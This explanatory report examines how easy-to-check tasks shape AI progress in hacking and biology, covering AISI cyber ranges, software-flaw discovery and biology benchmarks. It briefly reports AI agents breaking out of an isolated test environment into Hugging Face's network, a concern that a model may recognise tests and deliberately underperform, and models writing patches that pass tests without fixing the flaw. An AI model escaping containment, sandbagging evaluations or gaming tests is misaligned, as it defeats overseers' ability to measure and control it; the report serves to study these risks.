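A real attack requires many skills, and a model might do well on exercises that test each one but fail to combine them across a whole network. To test this, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability, was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, so its seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts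 and was the first to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

If AISI had checked only whether models reached the end, Opus 4.6 would have scored the same as a model that could not take the first step. Counting completed steps also measures partial progress. AISI could do this because it had built a route into the network and knew every step of it.

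The Last Ones was an easy target in other ways. The network was small and weakly defended, and the models started with access to it. No defender was watching, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable company networks once someone had given it a way in. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

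### Zero Energy

AISI's next major range, Zero Energy, was meant to be much harder. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the design. Most importantly, nobody had planted a route in (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The models received only the objective, to gain administrative control of the research part of the network (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The proof of success was a secret that only an intruder with that control could obtain.

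AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both of the newer OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the number of runs and the typical costs:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
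|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Even a perfect record over 12 runs does not show that a model always succeeds, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 about one time in twenty (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05).

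Besides applying known methods, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. It had been measuring the trend for years, but its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, also describes the institute as surprised.

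The jump from no successes to only successes may make the change look more abrupt than it was. OpenAI had released the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only in July, and AISI accepts that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. With no planted route, AISI could not list every step in advance, and a pass-or-fail result can't show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came.

AISI also listed several limits on the result. It had disabled the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or restrict help with hacking, so the runs measure the models' ability, not what a member of the public could get them to do. Automated protection was running, but no person or AI system responded to the alerts. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a smaller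 network offers fewer ways in but also leaves an attacker less to get through.

The most serious limit came from a setup mistake that gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They still had no login details, but AISI treats the runs as if the attacker already had a foothold. The 23 successes are sound evidence that the models could take over the research network from a foothold. They could all be false positives as evidence of a break-in from outside, because obtaining the secret proved only that the models had taken control of the network. This is the weakness against shortcuts in the table of Wei's properties. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

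AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because larger budgets, better supporting software or a person steering the model might improve it. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so Zero Energy is evidence about automation and not uplift. Constantin says Zero Energy also supports OpenAI's decision to give both models its highest rating for hacking ability.

Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, reached a more cautious conclusion about well-defended systems. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets, but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. Yet the same model beat Zero Energy every time, even though Zero Energy followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. "Hardened" evidently covers a wide range of difficulty, and we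 can't predict from either result how a particular company's network would fare.

### Did Mythos practise hacking?

The most direct way a good check could have made AI good at hacking is if developers trained models on hacking itself. In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that this happened with Mythos Preview. Millidge had no inside information and calls the argument highly speculative.

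Millidge considers hacking almost perfectly suited to training with verifiable rewards, because judging whether an attack succeeded is far easier than carrying one out and there is a vast amount of existing software to practise on. A model can learn from a success check only if it sometimes succeeds, and Anthropic's models were already good enough to do so because the company had concentrated on coding.

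Millidge thinks that making a model larger brings broad but modest gains, while targeted practice brings sharp gains in the abilities it targets. Mythos Preview improved enormously at hacking, substantially at software engineering and less in most other areas, and existing models still beat it in some. Models had made similar leaps in competition mathematics and programming the year before, when developers concentrated on those areas. From this pattern, Millidge concludes that Mythos Preview was probably the first model to get serious targeted training in hacking.

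Mythos Preview's better hacking could be one result of a generally better model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls it the company's most capable model to date and reports a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. After testing GPT-5.5, AISI warned that hacking ability is emerging from general gains in AI, according to the news site gentic.news. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that AISI took the GPT-5.5 results as a sign that the gains are not limited to one family of models. If special training at Anthropic caused the jump, OpenAI would have to have made a similar choice at about the same time. That is possible, since the companies compete closely, but general improvement explains why both companies' models got better at hacking without assuming that they made the same choice.

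The trend data give Millidge some support. AISI calculates that adding Mythos Preview to METR's software results shortens the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.0, whereas the model was well above the trend on AISI's hacking exercises. Special training would produce a larger jump in hacking than in software generally. But a single model can't move a doubling time very far, and Mythos Preview was close to the limit of what the hacking exercises can measure, so the difference may be smaller than it seems. There is also some disagreement, reviewed by Epoch AI, about how large the jump in hacking was.

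Millidge also predicted that, if training matters more than size, smaller models with openly available weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) should reach the level of Mythos Preview within a year, by April 2027. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Because open models were less than a year behind even before Mythos Preview, Millidge's prediction should come true whichever explanation is right, so it can't settle the dispute.

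Benchmark scores alone probably can't show whether models got better at hacking because they were trained on it or because of more general training. If models improve at many tasks, but especially at hacking, either explanation could be right, since general training may help some abilities more than others. Better evidence would come from comparing two versions of a model that differ only in whether their training included hacking.

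Automatic checks could matter under either explanation. If Millidge is right, models improved at hacking because hacking itself can be checked automatically. If they improved through general progress, much of that progress may still have come from practice on programming and mathematics, which can also be checked automatically. But the two explanations would lead a forecaster to watch different harmful tasks. On Millidge's account, the tasks to watch are those with a good check of their own, and a developer could slow progress on them by leaving them out of training. If general progress is the cause, models might still improve quickly at a harmful task that has no check but uses the same skills as harmless work they practise, and leaving that task out of training would help less.

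### A clear ending and an unclear middle

The secret at the end of a cyber range shows whether the whole attack worked, but not whether the hours of work before that were useful. An intruder may spend a long time on a dead end, and nobody can be sure it is one until the attack succeeds some other way or runs out of time.

Suppose a task has 32 steps, as The Last Ones does, and a model has the same chance p of completing each one. If a single failure ends the attempt, its chance of finishing the task is p^32.

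| Chance of completing each step | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3.4% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

A model that manages each step 80% of the time would finish about once in 1,260 attempts. That is far below the 2–3% success rate that several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted, so a check at the end would be almost useless for training it. At 90% per step, the check would just become useful. A perfect check on the outcome therefore predicts rapid progress only once a model can do most of the steps, which it has to learn some other way. According to Millidge, Mythos Preview learned them through coding practice.

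The same arithmetic helps explain why progress can look sudden. When the success rate per step rises from 90% to 99%, the chance of finishing rises from 3% to 72%. To anyone who sees only the final result, this small improvement at each step looks like a jump from nearly always failing to usually succeeding. Real steps differ in difficulty, so the table can't reproduce the results of any real range. But it suggests that testers who want early warning should also measure the parts of a long task, even when the check at the end is excellent.

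Longer tasks also make practice slower. Checking the secret takes less than a second, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took more than 15 hours. Zero Energy therefore gets the top score for speed on Wei's list, but on Karpathy's it scores much lower than a coding puzzle that takes a few minutes.

The middle of an attack is not completely uncheckable, though. Computers respond to what an intruder does, so a model can often see that something has failed and try again. Suppose the model with an 80% chance at each step notices every failure and can make up to three independent tries. Its chance of completing a step rises to

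1 − 0.2^3 = 0.992,

and its chance of finishing all 32 steps rises from 0.08% to about 77%. The hypotheses and experiments that AISI saw in Zero Energy may have served a similar purpose. An experiment gives a model an answer long before the end of the attack, even though no tester supplied a check at that point. Business strategy, Toner's example of desk work with no good check, has nothing comparable.

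These extra tries help so much only because failure has no consequences. In The Last Ones, setting off an alarm carried no penalty, and in Zero Energy nobody responded to one. If each failed try in the example also had a 10% chance of getting the intruder thrown out, the chance of finishing would fall from 77% to about 38%. The lack of defenders therefore makes each step easier and also removes one of the main obstacles to a long attack.

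Irregular's results suggest that AI's ability to avoid detection may be improving more slowly than its other hacking skills. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, average success rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting weaknesses. In evasion, which had by far the most room to improve, it rose from 51% to 52%. This is one comparison between two models, and it doesn't show why evasion improved less. Developers may have given evasion less attention, or it may be harder to learn because intruders don't always find out that they have been noticed.

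## Real software flaws: confirmed exploits, uncertain discoveries and actual attacks

Work on flaws in real software includes several tasks, some far easier to check than others. All take place on computers, draw on the same public code and security research, and matter to much the same companies. So if AI advances faster on one task than another, physical work and missing data probably don't explain why.

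A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the program should prevent. An exploit is code that uses the flaw.

### Four tasks and their checks

| Task | What a quick check can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a known flaw | The exploit gained the forbidden access | Whether it used the intended flaw or another one |
| Finding a new flaw that matters | Very little, unless the finder also builds an exploit | Whether the flaw is real, new and serious |
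| Fixing a flaw without breaking the software | Known exploits fail and the software's tests still pass | Other routes to the flaw, and side effects that no test covers |
| Running an undetected intrusion | The intruder reached the goal | Whether a defender noticed |

Exploits have the best automatic check. Epoch AI describes two benchmarks for them. ExploitGym gives a model descriptions of 898 real flaws, and the model succeeds on a flaw when it obtains a secret string. ExploitBench awards up to 16 points for each of 41 flaws, depending on how much control the model gains, so it also separates near misses from complete failures. ExploitGym's check is imperfect because a model could reach the string through a different flaw, so a second step is needed in which a language model judges whether the intended flaw was used.

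Someone who reports a new flaw has to be right that it is real, that nobody else has already reported it, and that it is serious enough to deserve attention. A working exploit proves that the flaw is real and gives some idea of how serious it is, but it can't show whether someone else has already reported it.

Automatic tests can only partly check a fix. One exploit proves that a program is vulnerable, but a fix works only if it closes every route. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 fix six serious and complex flaws under varying instructions. A fix counted only if it closed all known routes and changed nothing else about the software's behaviour. Both models seldom managed this. They often closed only some of the routes, or added code that passed the tests without removing the underlying cause.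 The study covered only six difficult flaws, so it doesn't show how well models handle routine fixes. But these failures are false positives of the kind that worries Gupta and Joshi, because training against such tests would reward them.

An intruder who wants to stay hidden has no quick way to check for success. If nothing happens, the defender may have missed the intrusion or may be watching to learn more. Suppose defenders notice half of all intrusions, and in 40% of those cases they watch quietly instead of throwing the intruder out. Then 70% of intrusions draw no visible reaction, including the 20% that defenders are watching, so an intruder who sees no reaction has still been noticed 29% of the time. The intruder may also not find out for months. Irregular's finding that evasion barely improved between two OpenAI models is consistent with the idea that tasks without quick checks are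 automated later. But there is less legitimate demand for undetected intrusion than for the other three tasks, so this comparison does not quite hold commercial interest constant.

### Epoch AI's review of Mythos

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model was much better than earlier ones at both finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and reached a different conclusion about each claim.

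For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and fitted a trend to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months. Some observers had seen no difference between the two models, partly because they looked at an early version of Mythos Preview or at benchmarks where both models already scored close to the maximum.

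Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models, so it counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations disclosed. Disclosures were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software with Mythos Preview, and such a large increase in searching would turn up more flaws even with an older model. Older models also already seemed good at this. The start-up AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it produced fewer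 false positives and better judged which flaws were serious.

Models have made a clear jump in exploiting software flaws, but their gain in finding flaws that matter is uncertain. Verifier's law would lead us to expect this difference, because a model can practise exploits against an automatic check, while practice at finding flaws that matter eventually needs an expert to sort the results.

The gain in finding flaws is uncertain, but it could still be large. Exploits have good benchmarks because they are easy to check, and finding flaws lacks such benchmarks partly because discoveries are harder to check. Even if Mythos Preview had improved equally at both, the review would have found clear evidence of improvement only for exploits.

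Epoch AI's evidence also fits poorly with the predicted order. If earlier models were already very good at finding flaws but could rarely build powerful exploits, AI reached a high standard first on the task that is harder to check. This may be because exploits are harder to build. Recognising suspicious code is closer to reading, which models learn from examples, while an exploit has to work against a program's defences. The law compares tasks of similar difficulty, so this case doesn't refute it, but ranking the two tasks by their checks alone would have given the wrong order.

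Model size could also explain why Mythos Preview improved so much. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi argues that Mythos fits the trend after accounting for the time that had passed and developers' renewed ability to build larger models. But this doesn't explain why the gain would be larger for exploits than for discovery.

Progress in exploiting flaws, a task with a good check, also made suspected flaws easier to check. Epoch AI attributes the lower rate of false positives partly to Mythos Preview's skill with exploits, because exploiting a flaw shows that it is real. A forecaster who rated the checks in 2025 and never updated the ratings would have missed this change.

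### From invented flaws to a backlog

For a while, AI made the search for flaws worse. People who maintain open-source projects received a flood of AI-written reports about flaws that did not exist. A convincing report took almost no effort to write, but maintainers had to spend time disproving it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, complained publicly about the problem in July 2025.

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes a change since then from "mostly slop" to "high-quality bug reports". It cites CyberGym, a benchmark on which models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. According to Epoch AI, models in CyberGym receive a description of each flaw and have to trigger it. That is closer to exploiting flaws than to finding them, which is what Anthropic says the benchmark tests. Users' accounts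 support Anthropic's claim of improvement better. Epoch AI notes that curl's maintainers and the internet company Cloudflare both remarked on how few false positives Mythos Preview produced.

Later results from curl were less favourable. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Stenberg received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analysed 34 by early November. Of the 25 he had settled, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six (24%) were real but minor. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its findings are true positives.

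The gap may come partly from what each figure covers, since Anthropic has begun to pass on reports that its own staff have not reviewed. It may also come from differences in the software being scanned. Suppose a scanner flags 90% of real flaws and 1% of harmless passages. In neglected code where one suspicious passage in 20 contains a flaw, 83% of its reports are correct. In well-audited code where only one in 300 does, 23% are correct. The share of false reports on one project can therefore mislead people about another.

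Fakes have also spread to exploit code. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that researchers at the security firm VulnCheck, who review exploits posted online, now commonly see fake AI-written exploits for prominent flaws. They most often reject a posting because it contains no exploit at all. Running an exploit would expose a fake, but nobody has to run one before posting it.

For serious researchers, the limit is now human time. In May 2026, according to a message on the Openwall (2026) mailing list, Anthropic described human review as "the rate limiting step". By October it had manually reviewed about 6,000 of over 29,000 candidate flaws, roughly a fifth. This matches Gan's formula, in which the share of output that people check falls as AI produces more.

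VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the researcher Patrick Garrity, examines Anthropic's public ledger of flaws. On 2 November the total stood at 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had published entries for 7,349:

| Status of published entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicate of another report | 1,654 |
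| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |

Garrity writes that 217 fixes for 37,966 findings looks like "a staggering failure". Almost 12,000 of the findings, but only 15 of the fixes, had come since early September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, objects that the ledger covers only open-source projects and leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. Garrity also tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, twice the number that the ledger marks as fixed, so the ledger is probably out of date. Even so, thousands of reports are waiting. The low number of fixes reflects how slowly people can confirm and repair flaws, and is weak evidence of how well AI finds them. Evidence from Mierczuk and colleagues suggests that AI can't yet take over the repairs without close supervision.

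### Twice the flaws, but not twice the attacks

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by 13 November 2026, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws recorded that year in the public CVE catalogue. Another counter, CVE.ICU, had slightly fewer the next morning and gives 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the influx to people searching for flaws with AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

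This steady share is less informative than it looks. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* notes that VulnCheck and others have been adding old records to the catalogue, which inflates the total. Zero Day Clock, which tracks both counts, does not divide one by the other, because more organisations may now register flaws, which increases only the number of records. A constant share of a fast-growing total would also mean that exploitation is growing fast. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year. If the 1.4% share also held for the November total, there would have been about 1,400 exploited flaws.

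The counts of exploited flaws are a better guide, and they have grown more slowly than the catalogue:

- VulnCheck's ratio was 1.9% in the first half of 2025. If that year's flaws arrived evenly, this is about 460 exploited flaws, so the 495 of early 2026 are an increase of only 8%.
- Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports figures from Cisco's security researchers. Recorded flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%.
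- Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. That is a rise of about two-thirds in the monthly rate.

*Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives Google's monthly averages for exploited flaws. The total rose from 10.5 to 18, and the number that attackers used before the software's maker knew of them rose from 8 to 11. The number that were already public therefore rose from about 2.5 to 7. These numbers are small, and more public flaws give attackers more to choose from. But attackers' activity increased most on the task with the clearest check, turning public flaws into working attacks, and Google's researchers think it's possible that AI is helping them do this.

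Evidence conflicts on how quickly attackers exploit new flaws. Carrier Management (2026) quotes an adviser at the security firm Recorded Future who puts the average time to exploit a flaw at 24 hours in 2026, down from 72 hours the year before. Yet The Next Web reports that the number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication has barely changed, at roughly 200 compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. Both could be true if attackers exploit about as many new flaws as before but do so sooner.

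### Why harm has lagged behind ability

So far, the ability to find and exploit flaws has grown faster than recorded attacks have. One likely reason is that attackers were never short of flaws. If they use 1 or 2% of those already public, thousands more make little difference to them. For example, Cisco's figures show that Microsoft published 1,415 flaws in October, and attackers were known to have exploited one.

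Defenders also had a head start, because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations first and many of the flaws found with AI so far were found by people who meant to get them fixed. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI tools, or 1.3%, about the same as for flaws in general. Garrity treats the low rate of exploitation among Anthropic's discoveries, 2 of 442, as evidence against the alarm that accompanied Glasswing. The low rate could equally mean that early warning worked, and many of the 442 are so recent that attackers may still exploit them.

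A real attacker also has to avoid notice and profit from the access after the exploit works, and neither step has a quick check. If AI improves mainly at the checkable steps, people have to do the rest, which limits how many attacks take place. This explanation fits verifier's law well, but the counts can't distinguish it from the other explanations.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test environment and into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Carrier Management, Bloomberg reported that the break-in took hours and would probably have taken people weeks. OpenAI had run the agents without the usual safeguards, so the incident is evidence of what AI agents can do, but not of what criminals can do with public models.

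The count of attacks is also limited, because a flaw enters the lists of exploited flaws only after somebody notices an attack. If AI made intruders better at hiding, the counts would stay low while the harm grew.

### Does defence lack a check?

That weakness leads to a common worry that AI will favour attackers if it learns best where success is easy to confirm. An attacker who obtains a secret knows at once that the exploit worked, but a defender who sees no breach may have stopped every attack, faced none or missed one.

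Much defensive work is easier to check than monitoring a live network, where the worry is justified. A company can try to exploit its own software, using the same excellent check as an attacker, and fix the flaws it finds. It can confirm within minutes that a fix blocks a known exploit, although it can't be sure that no other route exists. Defenders can also check their detection by staging an attack themselves, because they then know what there was to find and can count what they missed. Microsoft's CTI-REALM, one of the roughly fifteen benchmarks that Epoch AI gathered, does something similar. Models read reports about attackers and write rules for spotting them in computer logs, and the score depends on how well the rules work.

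It is the only one of those benchmarks explicitly devoted to defence, which suggests that defenders could use automatic checks more than they have. Staged attacks are also a limited test, because a rule that catches all of them may still miss a new kind of attack, just as code can pass its tests and fail in use.

Attackers have the same difficulty, since an intruder can learn as little from a quiet network as a defender can. A task is easy to check when someone can cause the event and see the result, as when exploiting a program or blocking a known exploit. This isn't possible when hiding from an unknown defender or trying to notice an unknown intruder. Verifier's law gives attackers no general advantage, but they may gain one in practice because they need only one working exploit, while defenders have to get their fixes installed everywhere.

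### Misuse so far

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre draws on classified intelligence as well as public reports, so it can see some of what the public counts miss. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of its annual review for the year to August 2026, describes AI as "already beginning to reshape" the threat. The centre judges that AI is highly likely to let hostile groups work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale, but unlikely to change their basic goals. In November the centre's chief said that criminals and states, including China and Russia, increasingly use AI in their operations, according to AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026).

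These statements describe uplift, meaning people using AI in attacks they were already carrying out, whereas the test networks measured automation. The statements also include no numbers, so they can't show which parts of an attack AI has improved most.

The NCSC's forecasts are more specific and repeatedly single out known flaws. In May 2025 it expected AI tools to improve attackers' ability to exploit known flaws by 2027. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC now expects attackers to use AI to exploit known flaws in ageing technology on a large scale by 2028. These forecasts put the task with the clearest check first, as verifier's law would. But this is also where defenders have left the most work undone, so a forecaster could have made the same prediction from the number of old, unrepaired systems, without considering verifiability.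 The NCSC went further in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on 1 December, the same day as AISI's Zero Energy results. It warned that the progress of leading models changes the risk for all organisations.

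## Biology: tests with answer keys and laboratory work without them

Biology tasks have very different success checks. A written question about viruses has an answer key, so a computer can mark it instantly. A computer can also score a prediction about what a protein does if someone has already measured that protein. Laboratory work is slower and more expensive, and when an experiment fails the cause is often unclear. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations as routine.

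| Task | Check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a written question | An answer key | Whether the person or model could do the work |
| Predicting a property of a protein | Existing measurements | Errors about proteins that nobody has measured |
| Rebuilding a published AI tool from its paper | The tool's published score | Flaws that the score doesn't cover |
| Choosing the next experiment | What an expert laboratory chose | Whether another choice was just as good |
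| Carrying out an experiment | A measurement, often days later | Which step went wrong |

Verifier's law predicts that AI will do best near the top of this table and worst at the bottom. The broad history fits this prediction. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) reported that major AI gains had come more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics, because biology depends on laboratory work. But laboratory work is also physical, which could also explain the slower gains, so better evidence comes from desk work with a poor check and physical work with a good one. Published results in biology cover both.

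### Exams that models pass

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tests AI models for abilities that could help someone misuse biology. Its Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical problems in virology research. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the test. The expert baseline is 21.6%. SecureBio leaves out questions that the model refused to answer, so the score measures the model's knowledge rather than how much help a member of the public could get from it.

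The experts' score looks low partly because the marking is strict. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out exactly the true ones, which can be checked quickly and automatically. A random guess would be right 1 time in 16 on a question with four statements, and 1 time in 1,024 on a question with ten.

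Yet recent progress on these tests has been slow. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher on the VCT than GPT-6 Astra. It also did slightly better on a test about human pathogens, but worse on one about molecular biology and another about highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio found no clear jump in biological ability. The test results in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) were similar. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) notes that scores fell slightly on the tests for OpenAI's "High" level of biological ability and rose slightly overall on those for the more serious "Critical" level. Mowshowitz also worries that the model may recognise tests and deliberately underperform, in which case its ability could have improved more than the scores show.

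If the slowdown is real, one reason may be that an answer key covers only questions experts have already answered, so it can't reward a discovery its writers didn't know about. A specialist also has to write each new virology question, while a model can practise exploits on a vast amount of existing software. Another possible reason is that developers chose not to train their models on such questions. Models can still beat individual experts, because the keys combine many specialists' knowledge.

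GPT-6.2 Astra did very well on a task closer to programming, recreating biological AI tools from published papers. These tools are specialised models that, for example, predict protein structures or design molecules. Some developers leave details out of their papers, partly to limit misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces ReproBAIT, a test developed with SecureBio of whether an AI agent can recreate such tools anyway. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards achieved between 77.9% and 106.6% of the published baselines, so some of its copies outperformed the originals. The result fits verifier's law, but it fits the digital explanation equally well, since the whole task takes place on a computer.

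### Desk work with a poor check

Choosing the next experiment is also desk work, but the real check on that choice is to run the experiment. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) uses laboratory archives to check such choices without new experiments. It gave AI agents the records available at the time of 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, and withheld what the scientists did next. It then marked each agent's choice against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on the real decision. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%.

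The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. Verifier's law offers a plausible explanation, since a model can learn facts from text but may need practice with experimental results, which arrive slowly, to learn which experiment to choose.

The low scores, however, partly reflect how Reilly and colleagues built the test, because they reworked any task that a model solved too easily. An agent also loses marks for a sensible choice if the laboratory made a different one. The test still shows that a task isn't necessarily easy for AI just because it is digital.

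Thinking of something new is even harder to check. OpenAI asked two experts in pandemic science to test whether GPT-6.2 Astra, without its safeguards, would produce ideas for novel biological threats. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes their verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative scenarios. The same model scored nearly three times the expert baseline on the VCT. One exercise with two judges is weak evidence, but it is consistent with verifier's law.

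Researchers can turn laboratory results into answer keys, though each one takes work. Turner describes Bio-Probe, in which a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. OpenAI wanted results that were not yet public and collected 21 from seven academics, far fewer than the hundreds of flaws in the hacking benchmark ExploitGym. Researchers can reuse large sets of measurements to score any number of prediction methods. OpenAI's EUREKA-Bench uses such data to test whether a model can invent these methods, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) includes a test of predicting protein function.

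### Novices in a laboratory and at a computer

Two studies published in February 2026 measured how much AI helps novices with biology. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran one in a physical laboratory. The data company Scale AI and SecureBio ran the other on computers.

| | Active Site | Scale AI and SecureBio |
|---|---|---|
| People | 153 novices, all randomly assigned | 57 novices, of whom 47 were randomly assigned |
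| Time | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours on the longest tasks |
| Comparison group | Internet without AI | Internet without AI |
| Models | Mid-2025 | Mid-2025 |
| Success with AI | 5.2% completed the core tasks | About 17% accuracy |
| Success without AI | 6.6% completed the core tasks | About 5% accuracy |

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial. Participants, mostly undergraduates, attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They had safety training but no technical guidance. About half could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

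Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did slightly worse, with an uplift of 0.79. But there were only nine successes in total, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut people's chances by three-quarters or more than doubled them. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

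The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, and it successfully grew cells about six days sooner on average. After seeing that few participants completed the tasks, Hong and colleagues designed an analysis that pooled all five. In that analysis, AI made success at a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably gave novices some help, but the trial can't show how much.

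The computer-based study found a clearer benefit. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without AI, mostly on written questions. The other 47, who could program, did longer technical tasks either with or without AI. Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, or about 3.4-fold. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%.

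If accuracy without AI is 5%, the confidence interval for the computer tasks corresponds to an uplift of roughly 2.4 to 5.3, which barely overlaps with the laboratory estimate of 0.74 to 2.62. The same generation of models therefore probably helped novices more at a computer than in a laboratory.

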